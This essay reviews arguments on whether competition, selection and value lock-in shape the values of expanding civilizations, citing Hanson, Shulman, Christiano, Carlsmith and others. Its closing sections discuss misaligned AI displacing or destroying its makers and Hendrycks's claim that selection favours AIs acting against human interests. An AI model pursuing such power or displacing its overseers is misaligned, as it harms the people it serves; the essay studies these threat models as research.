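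Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Three things could prevent it: a world government, strong cooperation among independent powers, or defences so effective that societies could ignore their rivals. If each independently had a 50% chance of failing, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least one in eight. This calculation assumes that competition would prevail if all three failed, which seems too strong if some of our values also help us compete.

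Cooperation to end a race works best when everyone dislikes the race. Carlsmith contrasts an arms race, which both sides would prefer to end, with a race against agents who want growth for its own sake. Two countries can agree to build fewer weapons and spend the savings on what they care about. An agent who wants only to consume and grow would have no reason to accept such a deal, so the others might have to prevent such agents from gaining power. Carlsmith worries that the control needed to do this could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Hanson also doubts that such control would be worthwhile. He argues that a government that stopped evolution could protect its people's values only until they met expanding aliens, and that it might preside over a slow decline in the meantime.

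### Selection within and between civilizations

Buhler's Grabby Values Selection Thesis (2023) extends Hanson's argument to alien civilizations. Buhler calls values "grabby" if they lead their holders to take and keep territory. He argues that competition within a civilization favours grabby values far more strongly than competition between civilizations does, and a simple calculation supports this view.

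If two lineages in one civilization grow at 2.0% and 2.1% a year, then after 10,000 years the faster one has grown by more than the slower one by a factor of

(1.021 / 1.020)^10,000 ≈ 18,000

Neither lineage could actually grow that fast for that long. At 2% a year, a single colonist would have about 10⁸⁶ descendants after 10,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the same ratio could arise in a population of constant size if one lineage slowly displaced the other. A lineage that began as one-thousandth of such a population would make up about 95% of it by the end.

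Fast-growing lineages can displace others only if they can take resources from them or claim whatever becomes free. If the law protected everyone's holdings and prevented anyone from being outbid for the necessities of life, slow-growing lineages would keep what they had, and their share would stop shrinking once there was nothing left to claim.

Between civilizations, speed differences have a much smaller effect. A civilization that expands at 0.81 of light speed for a given time fills only about 4% more space than one that expands at 0.80:

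(0.81 / 0.80)³ ≈ 1.04

Even a civilization expanding at light speed would fill less than twice as much space as one expanding at 80% of that speed. The size of a lineage can compound every year, whereas the volume of a sphere grows only with the cube of its radius. Civilizations that stay at home would occupy very little space by comparison, but among those that expand, the most fanatical would have little advantage over more moderate rivals.

 

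The physics of fast travel narrows the gap further. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers a civilization that can convert matter entirely into energy. If it uses a share f of its launch resources to build probes and the rest to accelerate them, their speed as a fraction of light speed is

v = √(1 − f²)

Using half of the resources for acceleration gives 87% of light speed, and using 90% gives 99.5%. Raising the figure from 90% to 99% adds only another half a percent to the speed and leaves a tenth as many probes. A civilization willing to sacrifice almost everything for speed would therefore expand only slightly faster than one willing to sacrifice somewhat less.

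Long flights could also weaken selection within a civilization. Sandberg points out that Hanson's settlers make many short trips, so selection acts over many generations, whereas probes sent straight to distant galaxies would need only a few. If one type of settler has 1% more successful offspring per generation, its numbers relative to the others rise about 21,000-fold over a thousand generations but only 2% over two. Hanson explicitly assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in one voyage. The strength of selection at the frontier therefore depends partly on how far a seed can reliably and rapidly travel in one voyage, which nobody knows yet.

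Minds at home could copy themselves many times while a single probe was in transit, so long flights would not stop competition among them. Only value lock-in or some other restraint would stop it.

### Whether concern about suffering is a handicap

Buhler also argues that concern about suffering is especially likely to lose out. He imagines two groups that both want to fill space with pleasure, only one of which also minds causing suffering. If careless expansion would create 2 units of suffering for every 10 units of pleasure, the indifferent group can ignore the suffering. The concerned group counts it against expansion, which Buhler calls a disvalue penalty, and so has a reason to slow down or leave some places unsettled.

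Buhler argues that the concerned group could not leave all its precautions against suffering until after it had expanded. It would have to prepare for conflict with other civilizations before meeting them, and it would need to know whether the software running its expansion could suffer. Mistakes in passing on its values would also be riskier for it than for the other group, because a machine meant to create pleasure might create pain if its design were slightly wrong. Buhler expects that if members of the concerned group joined the other group's project to make it safer, they would gradually stop objecting or lose their positions.

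How much these precautions matter depends on whether they delay the group once or hold it back continually. Spending a thousand years on study would matter very little in a race across a billion light-years. Sandberg calculates that probes travelling at close to light speed could make up the delay by flying about one part in a million faster. The same delay could be decisive in a race for stars a few light-years away. A permanent handicap would be worse still. If pain made digital workers more productive, and refusing to use it reduced annual growth from 2.1% to 2.0%, the concerned group would suffer the 18,000-fold disadvantage calculated above. Buhler gives reasons to expect some disadvantage but does not estimate its size.

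Concern about suffering might also bring advantages. One reader of Buhler's argument drew on the physicist David Deutsch to reply that a society must welcome criticism and correct its errors to have lasting success, which should lead to moral progress as well as better science. That seems plausible up to a point, but a society can be open to criticism from its scientists while ignoring the animals or machines that suffer for its benefit. Another reader noted that religious people seem to have more children than others, even though they devote much effort to worship. This may be because values that seem burdensome can hold a community together.

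Hanson's equations contain no term for suffering, so Buhler's conclusion does not follow from them. They do imply that frontier settlers would spend little on anything that didn't speed them up, presumably including help for outsiders. But Hanson also expects intense competition to favour close cooperation within groups of settlers, who would avoid sending seeds to the same star and work together to keep others out. This resembles parochial altruism more than universal selfishness.

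Carlsmith lists other ways decent agents might be at a disadvantage. They might refuse to lie or steal, have fragile biological people to protect, or devote more resources to making sure their successors share their values. Some of these could also be strengths, since an agent known for honesty can make agreements that a known liar cannot.

### The race for AI as a test

The race to build advanced AI is a small test of whether expansion-minded people gain power. One commenter found them only somewhat overrepresented in that race and added that even this could reverse, for example if the US government nationalized the leading projects. Buhler replied that the relevant competition has not started, because nobody is yet racing to settle space. He expects selection to become visible once people who want to expand at any cost compete with people who insist on expanding safely.

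His answer is reasonable, but it means that the race for AI cannot support his thesis much either. Even if selection were as strong as in the two-lineage example, the faster lineage would gain only about 2% on the other in twenty years, too little to detect among a handful of companies. The race is a better test of value erosion, which can happen within a few years if competitors abandon commitments that slow them down.

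Assadi gives two reasons why selection may be weak now and stronger later. Many people live far above subsistence and can keep customs that don't help them compete. Technology also changes so quickly that a practice may lose its advantage before it spreads. A practice with an advantage of 0.1% a year needs about 700 years to double its numbers relative to a rival, and the industrial revolution began less than 300 years ago. If progress reached its limits and population growth used up the surplus, small advantages would have much longer to accumulate.

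## The view that values can survive competition unchanged

Small advantages accumulate only if competitors behave differently. An agent that wants to fill galaxies with happy people needs territory first, just like an agent that wants only territory. The first agent could do everything the second does until its territory was secure, and then start creating happy people. If almost any patient agent would do the same, competition would barely favor one over another, and their final values would survive unchanged. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012, and to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who developed it a year later.

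### What kindness costs a colonizer

Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land.

Each probe has to carry an AI, maps of the sky and a vast technical library. Shulman supposes that instructions to create happy lives later would add about one part in a billion to this data. The data would make up only a small part of a probe's mass, most of which would be engines, fuel, shielding and factories, so he guesses that the instructions might slow the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about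 four days at close to light speed, and chance differences in the spacing of stars would matter far more.

These figures are rough, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. If Shulman's estimate were a million times too low, the Eudaimonians would still fall behind by only a millionth of the distance.

The argument works only if the race ends. With an endless supply of unclaimed galaxies, even a lag of one part in a trillion would eventually let the Locusts surround their neighbours. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away, so only those within some billions of light-years can be reached. The argument also requires the Eudaimonians' instructions to survive copying. Accurate copying is easier for computers than for animals because a computer can compare several copies and correct the errors.

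Both civilizations would waste resources at first, for instance by burning up whole solar systems to help the probes at the front. As the reachable universe filled up, they would gain less from extra speed, and the Eudaimonians would stop wasting resources. One reader objected that competing this hard and then stopping takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who has it.

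Shulman estimated only the competitive disadvantage of planning to be kind later. Being kind during the race could be a much greater disadvantage, for example if the fastest way to build probes used digital workers who suffered.

### Selection for patience

*Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) describes two reasons for hope. People who want good lives for themselves might bargain their way to a good world, or altruists might use their influence to create one. Christiano thinks altruism can survive further evolution, because an altruist who cares about the future has as much reason to survive and gather resources as an egoist does. Many people instead expect evolution to strip away empathy and leave self-interest, which would rule out the second reason for hope.

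Human history does not fit this view, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals, including humans, rarely work backwards from a distant goal. They follow drives that helped their ancestors reproduce, so selection could act only on those drives. People also cannot copy their values into their children. A charitable foundation has the same difficulty because it grows by hiring, so its values drift back towards those of the people it can hire. If machines could plan far ahead and pass on their goals exactly, neither limit would apply to them.

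Among such planners, Christiano expects selection to favour patience. Patient investors end up with more wealth, and people who care about the government of the next century will use their political influence to shape that government rather than to win victories today. After a thousand years, the most influential agents would be those whose predecessors cared about what would happen that far ahead. Preferences about one's own near future would fade.

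Christiano guesses that humanity's remaining long-term preferences would resemble the moral views people state today. He expects a bargain among them to produce a future perhaps ten times worse than his own ideal, but not a thousand times worse. He admits that he has mostly observed academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

This is a guess about humans. An alien that patiently wants to fill space with pyramids would compete as well as a patient altruist. So for other civilizations, the argument predicts only that competition among far-sighted planners preserves the mix of long-term values they had when they began planning. Accident, kin selection and culture would already have shaped that mix.

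One commenter asked whether planners with stable values could compete at all, since the first ones humans build might be less efficient than messier systems whose goals drift, and might lose to them before their patience became an advantage. Christiano put the chance that humanity would handle the transition above 50% but below 90%. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of his essay, adds that people with good values might gain most of the influence and still fail to make the future go well.

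### Which investors survive

Economists have studied a similar question in financial markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that if investors can trade claims on every possible event, patience and beliefs alone determine who survives. In *The Market Organism* (2006), the same economists give each investor a survival index:

s = ln β − Σ p × ln(p/q)

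Here β is the discount factor, the weight an investor gives to the next period compared with this one. The sum runs over the possible events, p is an event's true probability, and q is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum is zero for accurate beliefs and grows as they become less accurate. An investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

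For example, a fair coin might decide which of two assets pays out in each period.

| Investor | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but less patient | 0.98 | 50% | −0.020 |
| Patient and slightly wrong | 0.99 | 55% | −0.015 |
| Patient and badly wrong | 0.99 | 60% | −0.030 |

The patient investor with slightly wrong beliefs ends up with nearly all the wealth. The formula doesn't include tastes, so how much satisfaction investors get from a given amount of consumption doesn't affect the result. By analogy, someone who saves to build temples should do as well as someone who saves to buy yachts.

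The analogy supports Christiano, but it also shows that generous investors lose market share unless they delay their giving. In the simplest version of the model, an investor with a discount factor of 0.99 consumes 1% of her wealth each period and invests the rest. If she also gave away 1% of what she had left, she would invest about 98%, and her share of the market would shrink as if she were impatient.

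### Where the parallel with markets fails

Blume and Easley's result no longer holds in general when investors cannot insure against every risk, and their tastes can then affect who survives. For example, an investor who fears a bad year but can't insure against it might save more and outlast a bolder one.

Tastes also affect who survives when the economy grows. Blume and Easley assume that total resources stay below some limit, and warn that their conclusions may fail if resources grow too quickly. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that in a growing economy, the investor who is less averse to risk survives. In standard models, people who are very averse to risk also gain little from extra wealth once they are rich, so they have less reason to save for a future in which everyone will be richer. Settling space would bring enormous growth, so it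 might favour agents who want a thousandth galaxy almost as much as the first over agents who would be content with a few.

*Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (Majumdar, 2026) cites Jaroslav Borovička's result that investors with less accurate forecasts can come to dominate under some attitudes to risk and timing. According to *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), how fast investors learn can decide which of them survive, because small differences in returns compound.

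Majumdar also compares an investor who forecasts growth correctly with one whose errors change over time. The second investor's share of consumption falls to zero only if her squared errors add up to infinity. If her error halved every year, the squared errors would add up to 4/3 of the first year's squared error, and she would keep a share forever. A civilization whose scruples held it back less and less might similarly lose some territory but not all of it.

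All these models assume that property is secure, so no investor can increase her share by attacking another. But a civilization that saves for a billion years has to defend its savings for that whole time.

### Ways to stop selection

A civilization might not have to win a long competition if it could end the competition or stop its own values from changing, which is called value lock-in. Assadi explains how AI could make lock-in possible. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not age, and people could copy them and perhaps restore an earlier version if their goals drifted.

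Comparing several copies of a goal can make accidental changes extremely rare. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point. If three copies fail independently and the machine uses the majority version, the chance of a wrong result is about three in a trillion. This protects the wording of a goal better than its meaning. A machine that perfectly preserved an instruction to make people happy would still have to decide what counts as a person among beings its makers never imagined, and every copy might make the same mistake.

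If several rival powers each locked in their values, selection among them would continue, since the faster-growing ones would still gain on the rest. A single governing power could stop it by banning practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Assadi thinks such a power could arise by agreement or by conquest, perhaps after AI had made one country's economy grow much faster than the others'. The largest human communities have grown from bands to empires and superpowers, which suggests that a world government might come next. But no state has ruled the whole world, and even a government that lasted a million years would cover only about a thousandth of the time Earth is likely to remain habitable.

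Independent powers could instead try to restrain one another by treaty. They might jointly build robots to enforce it, but each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the design. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how hard tampering could be to detect. Contestants wrote nuclear inspection software that was meant to look honest to expert judges while passing off fake warheads as real. The winning program did this by changing how much of the data it analysed.

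### Strategies that a good agent could not copy

Carlsmith uses Christiano's term, the strategy-stealing assumption, for the idea behind Shulman's and Christiano's arguments. The assumption is that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can adopt whatever strategies work for others. Carlsmith separates the labour that gets things done from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does all the guarding, but the parents' values still direct it. Human labour probably won't be able to compete with advanced AI, but human values could still compete if AIs worked on their behalf.

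Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. His main example is Locusts, which might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A civilization that wanted to use its galaxies would not do this. Expanding 1% faster would let it fill about 3% more space, so with no rivals nearby, the extra speed would be worth at most about 3% of its resources. Even an agent that wanted only paperclips would refuse to burn everything. Locusts could therefore gain an advantage over nearly everyone else, however well the others planned.

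Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion, and agents who don't stop to reflect may move faster than those who do. One reader of the talk thought a race to launch probes could do as much damage in this way as Locusts.

When an audience member asked how general these failures were, Carlsmith conceded that he was free to pick the rival from all possible value systems. That makes it easy to invent a rival that beats any given agent, but real-world competition might never produce it. He also doubts that value systems can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and if value systems are like this, one won't necessarily defeat all the others.

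Beren Millidge, in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), argues that competition often preserves variety. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet many kinds survive. When one kind becomes common, others gain by specializing against it, a process biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

Millidge also argues that competition produced human kindness and could produce something similar among AIs. This would require many agents of roughly equal power who deal with one another repeatedly and remember how others behaved. It would also require limits on their ability to calculate. In his view, a rule like "thou shalt not steal" is a shortcut for agents who can't work out in each case whether stealing would benefit them. AIs that could work this out might cooperate all the time without valuing cooperation.

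This reassurance differs from Shulman's, because competition might keep recreating some cooperative values while replacing the particular ones a civilization began with. A reader of Millidge's talk added that human kindness evolved among people of similar power, and that the way humans have treated other species is not encouraging.

### Fast, lasting and perhaps quiet

Selection among civilizations could also favour a style of expansion that neither Shulman's Locusts nor his Eudaimonians follow. The philosophers Simon Friederich and Sylvia Wenmackers accept that the civilizations occupying the most space would be long-lived and fast, always expanding at close to the highest possible speed. But they doubt Hanson and colleagues' claim that such civilizations would also be "loud", meaning that they visibly transform the regions they control.

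Hanson and colleagues suggest that rapid expansion may require so much energy that settlers would have to rebuild whole solar systems. Friederich and Wenmackers reply that rebuilding takes time and might slow the settlers down. Small probes could instead run on nuclear fuel gathered from planets and their atmospheres, with effects too slight to see from afar. A civilization might also be loud because it wanted to turn all matter into something it valued, such as happy digital minds, but one that expanded out of curiosity or to detect threats early would not have that reason.

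Friederich and Wenmackers's main argument concerns what happens when two fast civilizations meet. At least one loses if each tries to eliminate the other, whereas both can keep expanding if they share the space. They therefore conjecture that the most successful civilizations would aim to coexist, at least with others that signalled the same intention, and would plan for this from the start. Transforming a region could make it useless to a future partner, draw attention to its resources, or lead strangers to expect aggression and strike first.

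The argument is more convincing about fighting than about quietness. A civilization that left its stars untouched would have less industry to defend itself with than a neighbour that built on all of its own. Two loud civilizations could also coexist by agreeing on a border, without sharing any space. The authors call their reasons highly speculative, but no more so than the reasons on the other side.

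Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves once they develop powerful enough weapons, which would leave mostly peaceful ones to settle the galaxy. This would determine who controls most of the resources only if almost no aggressive civilizations survived, because one that did could spread very far.

Even if Friederich and Wenmackers are right about quietness, we could infer little from it about a civilization's final values. Curiosity, fear and a desire for dominance could each lead a civilization to expand quickly and hide its presence. A quiet civilization would show that values can survive in a crowded universe, but those values might give it little reason to use what it controls.

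### Where the two views part

An agent that diverts many resources to other goals during a race will probably lose to one that does not. The disagreement is partly about how much decent agents would have to divert before the race ended. Suppose settlers travel 10 light-years at a time at almost light speed, and stop for an extra year at each star to make sure they are harming nobody. They would advance about 9% more slowly than settlers who skipped the extra year, and fill about 25% less space in the same time. If they travelled 10 million light-years at a time, the extra year would slow them by only one part in ten million. Settlers whose values let them postpone all such care until after the race would be at almost no disadvantage in either case.

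The plan to expand first and spend later also requires settlers to keep what they take. Assadi compares strong defences to the sea around the Andaman Islands, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so far that no attacker could cross between them. Nobody knows whether attack or defence would have the advantage before then. A reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence would win at about 80%, and so expected unrestrained competition with Locusts to reduce the future's value by about 20%. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. He suspects that no aliens are close enough to matter, but agrees with Hanson that restraint at home would leave a civilization vulnerable if it met power-seeking aliens.

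A shared limit on expansion speed would help values survive. The physicist Jay Olson argues that all technologically mature civilizations would quickly discover the same practical limit, and that any ambitious one would expand at close to that speed. If so, the Locusts would gain very little from being willing to burn a galaxy for speed. But the limit would have to apply to the overall pace of expansion, including the time settlers spend building new probes, because a civilization that travels as fast as its rivals could still fall behind if it builds more slowly.

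The last point of disagreement is when lock-in would happen. Selection between lineages that grow at slightly different rates has little effect over a century but an enormous one over ten thousand years. A civilization that fixed its values soon after building superintelligence would escape nearly all of that selection. It would also keep whatever its leaders happened to want at the time, including any cruelty or error they had not yet noticed.

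## Which civilizations reach superintelligence, and whether it inherits their values

The people who control superintelligence when a civilization locks in its values are unlikely to be typical of their species, and their species may not be typical of intelligent life. Some civilizations probably destroy themselves before they develop superintelligence. Others may build machines with goals their makers do not share.

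### A series of races

Riché argues in *The Convergent Path to the Stars* that the people who shape the first superintelligence are the winners of a long series of races. He thinks the leader takes nearly everything in many of these races.

| Competitors | What Riché expects to win |
|---|---|
| Kinds of life | Carbon-based life that depends on water |
| Planets | Planets of moderate size, with dry land and an atmosphere that is neither too thin nor too thick |
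| Species | One of the first able to build advanced technology, probably a large-brained social animal that lives on land and can grasp things |
| Regions | Places with good farmland, accessible energy and natural trade routes |
| Countries | Rich, technologically advanced countries with a lot of economic freedom |
| Companies | Digital businesses that grow quickly and can afford to develop AI |
| Individuals | Clever, ambitious people, some with wealth or political power and others with technical skill |

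He calls the final winners "shapers". They are the smallest group whose characteristics would give 80% of the predictive power of the whole civilization's characteristics. On Earth, there might be about ten shapers if a few people control AI, or about ten thousand if control is more widely shared.

Competition between kinds of life shows why Riché expects such lopsided results. Estimates of how often life leads to a space-faring civilization vary by 40 or more orders of magnitude. If the rates for two kinds of life were drawn independently and evenly across those orders of magnitude, they would have only about a 5% chance of being within a factor of ten of each other. One kind would almost certainly appear far more often and earlier, and would claim most of the resources.

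That may be right, but we can infer very little about values from the winning chemistry. Octopuses, cod, honeybees and marmosets behave very differently, though all are made of carbon compounds and water and live on the same planet. We can learn more about values from the later races, but their outcomes are less certain. Riché links technological leadership to economic freedom and, through it, to political freedom, yet the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit.

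Several rounds of mild selection can have a large combined effect if they all favour the same trait. Suppose one person in ten is unusually ambitious, and ambition makes people five times as likely to get through each of three stages of a career. Among those who get through all three, the odds of being unusually ambitious are 1/9 × 5 × 5 × 5, or about 14 to 1, so roughly 93% are unusually ambitious. We could therefore predict with some confidence that the people who control superintelligence in any civilization will be ambitious and good at working with others.

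For values that don't affect who wins, however, a small group of shapers makes a civilization harder to predict. Suppose a fifth of a population cares about animal suffering, and this has no effect on anyone's career. Among ten thousand shapers, the share who care would almost certainly be between 18% and 22%. Among ten, there would be an 11% chance that nobody cared and a 3% chance that at least half did. Two civilizations with identical populations could then treat animals very differently because of who happened to be in charge.

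Riché presents only the case for a narrow range of shapers, and most of the traits he lists are abilities or habits that help people win, whatever their goals. An ambitious engineer, for example, might want to cure diseases, become famous or please a god. Competition may narrow the range of final values too, but probably by much less.

### Whether reckless civilizations destroy themselves

Riché expects self-destruction to have a much weaker effect than the races. Other writers expect a larger effect, because self-destruction could remove entire civilizations with dangerous values.

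Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that we see no sign of aliens because no civilization can sustain exponential growth for long enough to cross the galaxy. Those that try either slow down or collapse, and the slower ones have not reached us yet. Many people instead conclude that there are no other civilizations in the galaxy, because one that kept expanding could cross it in 1 to 100 million years and the galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old.

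Their evidence comes from human societies. The !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert did not grow exponentially, although they are as intelligent as anyone else. According to a common account, the people of Easter Island used up their resources and suffered a severe decline. This account now looks doubtful, because in 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues found no sign in ancient DNA of a population crash before Europeans arrived.

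There is also a mathematical reason why growth must slow. If a population grows by a fraction g each year and keeps the same density, the radius of the space it fills has to grow by about g/3 a year. The edge then moves faster as the sphere gets larger, and it reaches the settlers' top speed v when the radius is

r = 3v/g

In 2002 the engineer Colin McInnes calculated this limit for 1% annual growth and settlers who travel at the speed of light. Starting from a sphere the size of Earth, they would reach it after about 8,000 years, at a radius of 300 light-years. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) repeated the calculation for a more realistic 5% of light speed. The settlers then reach the limit after 7,000 years, at a radius of only 15 light-years, which contains about 52 stars.

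All civilizations face this limit, whatever their values, and to survive it they only need to grow more slowly. They could do that out of concern for others, out of fear for themselves, or because a dictator rationed births. Haqq-Misra and Baum's claim is about growth, not kindness. They also accept that the limit might not apply until a civilization has filled its solar system, and that sustained exponential growth might be possible even if nobody in our galaxy has managed it.

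Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, extend the argument to values, suggesting that uncooperative civilizations may not last as long because refusing to cooperate is risky. The long-lived civilizations that explore the galaxy may therefore have outgrown aggression. Sustainable societies on Earth also tend to protect their ecosystems. But Baum and colleagues note that some people protect a forest because they need it and others because they value the forest itself. Only the second motive would give anyone a reason to protect the forests of a planet they did not need.

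Baum and colleagues also describe an important exception, a "maximally expansive" civilization that limits its growth only enough to avoid collapse. It would still take Earth's resources and destroy humanity if we got in the way. Another civilization might collapse, recover and start expanding again with the same aims.

Wiley objects that Earth's history suggests the opposite. Rapidly expanding Western societies took over much of the planet, while the !Kung San did not. This is good evidence that fast expanders defeat slow ones on a single planet, but weak evidence that they survive their own technology. Humans have had nuclear weapons for less than a century, and if expansion had ended in extinction on some other planet, nobody there would be left to draw the opposite lesson.

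Wiley's other objection, that colonies around different stars would be too far apart to cause one another's collapse, is more convincing, since few people or goods could travel between them. If each of 50 colonies had an independent 90% chance of collapse, the chance that all of them collapsed would be 0.9^50, or about half a percent. Self-destruction therefore has to happen before a civilization settles other stars. It would also have to happen to almost every civilization to explain why we see nobody, though a much weaker filter could still change which values are common.

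### How much a filter changes

Suppose 100 restrained civilizations and 100 reckless ones develop dangerous technology, and 60 of the restrained ones survive but only 20 of the reckless ones do. These figures are invented to illustrate how a filter and resource weighting can work against each other.

| | Restrained | Reckless | Restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilizations at the start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
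| Survivors | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Resources if a reckless survivor takes three times as much | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Resources if a reckless survivor takes ten times as much | 60 | 200 | 23% |

The filter makes restrained civilizations three times as common as reckless ones, but if each reckless survivor takes three times as many resources, the two groups use the same amount in total. In general, the two effects cancel when reckless survivors each take more resources by the same factor that restrained civilizations are more likely to survive.

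Greater speed alone probably could not give reckless survivors three times as much space, since even expanding at light speed fills less than twice the space that expanding at 80% of light speed does. A large gap would more likely arise because many restrained civilizations never settle space. If only one in three restrained survivors did, there would be 20 expanding civilizations of each kind, and the restrained share would again be 50%.

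Some studies of the future do connect restraint with not expanding to other stars. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) describes possible futures for Earth's technology. In the three that reach long-term stability with no net growth, nobody starts a programme of interstellar expansion. The future with the fastest growth includes interstellar exploration intended to lead to expansion. A later paper, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), cites a similar choice that Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed in 2022, in which a civilization either grows until it burns out or deliberately limits its expansion to reach a lasting balance. These are scenarios, not observations, and a civilization could keep expanding while using resources sustainably on every planet it settled.

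In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Daniel Vallstrom gives another reason why civilizations might stay small. He argues that the benefits of material resources often grow only logarithmically, as human well-being does with income. Going from a million galaxies to ten million would then be worth no more than going from one to ten. Extra settlements also soon stop adding much safety. If each settlement independently has a 50% chance of preserving something, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten will preserve it, so there is little reason to build a thousand.

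Agents who valued resources in this way might well stop early. But agents who wanted as many happy people or as many paperclips as possible would gain just as much from the last galaxy as from the first. If even a few civilizations had such goals, they would end up with most of the resources. Vallstrom's argument is therefore a better prediction about the typical civilization than about the resource-weighted average.

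How long a civilization spends in danger also affects its chance of survival. If the yearly risk of destruction is h and the danger lasts T years, the chance of survival is (1 − h)^T. A reckless civilization that has a 1% yearly risk and takes 50 years to get through the dangerous period has about a 61% chance. A careful civilization that has a quarter of the yearly risk but takes 200 years has about the same chance. Filters like nuclear war would therefore favour careful civilizations only if those civilizations did not take too long to get through the dangerous period.

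Building superintelligence quickly could shorten the dangerous period by helping a civilization prevent wars and epidemics sooner, but people who hurry may be more likely to lose control of it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that the rarest step is the move from industry on one planet to AI-run industry that keeps expanding through space, because this step requires both long-term stability and control of AI. If so, most civilizations that spread would control their machines. However, a misaligned AI could displace its makers and then build industry in space, so loss of control would stop expansion only if the AI was unable to continue alone or had no goal that led it to.

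### When machines want something else

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has guessed that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He calls the guess wild and has little argument for it beyond a sense that alignment is "hard but not that hard". He is pessimistic about humanity but thinks many species may be smarter than us, think more coherently or coordinate better by the time they reach our level of technology. A species with a hive mind, for example, would not need to rush AI development.

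If m is the fraction of civilizations whose AI is misaligned, the average value of their futures is

V = (1 − m) × A + m × B

Here A is the average value of futures in which the makers' values survive, and B is the average where misaligned AI takes over. The table sets A at 1 and shows V for different values of m and B.

| Share misaligned | B = 0.5 | B = 0 | B = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
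| One in three (Soares's guess) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Nine in ten | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.35 |

If the future a civilization would make for itself is worth 1, and a misaligned AI's future is worth 0.5 rather than 0, the average across civilizations rises by 0.05 when one in ten fails to align its AI and by 0.45 when nine in ten fail. Soares expects misaligned AI to produce much worse futures than most evolved aliens would.

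These averages count every civilization equally. If misaligned machines made up a third of civilizations and each took twice as many resources as the others, they would control half of all resources. They might take more because they had no fragile creators to protect, or because value erosion had already removed whatever restrained their creators. They might also take less. Riché mentions AIs that could destroy their creators but not survive without them, which would leave no space-faring civilization.

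Soares seems to expect evolved aliens and misaligned AI built by aliens to spread about equally well. If humanity never builds superintelligence, he gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually overwhelm us and a 30% chance that misaligned AI does. Misaligned AI therefore accounts for three-eighths of the cases in which either one overwhelms us, close to its one-third share of civilizations.

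A misaligned AI may still keep some of its makers' values. It might keep their love of music but lose their concern for honesty, or it might keep none of their values and turn every planet into paperclips. If most alignment failures were partial, the earlier effects of biology and culture would largely survive, and B might be fairly close to A.

Alignment could also change which values are common, because some values may be easier to pass on than others. In a discussion of Soares's estimates, one participant imagined an alien that only wanted to fill the universe with computing machinery. If it built an AI that wanted to calculate pi, the AI would fill the universe with computing machinery to do so, and the alien would get what it wanted by accident. Beings with many different values would be much less likely to get what they wanted this way. If single-minded and complicated species were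 equally common at the start, but single-minded species succeeded 80% of the time and complicated species 40%, single-minded species would make up two-thirds of the successes.

When we compare humanity with aliens, we therefore have to allow for the possibility that either fails to align its AI. Riché argues that humanity and alien civilizations can be treated as random draws from the same population, because each has some chance of succeeding. A misaligned AI is not a draw from that population, so releasing one is not the same as letting another civilization take over. An Earth that had already solved alignment would not be a typical draw either, since some other civilizations would fail to solve it.

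### Whether AI training is natural selection

According to the textbook AI Safety Book, AI development probably meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in success. Developers produce many versions of a system, base new versions on old ones and abandon those that do badly.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition may lead developers to weaken their safety measures, so that natural selection determines which AIs spread. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, the AIs that spread would increasingly act against human interests. If he is right and other civilizations face the same pressures, many of them might lose control to AIs selected for their ability to spread.

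*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" to describe traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. Its examples include AIs that help people develop more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand. An AI could do that because it sincerely wants to be useful. So even if Hendrycks is right about how power will shift, it would not follow that the AIs would want power for its own sake.

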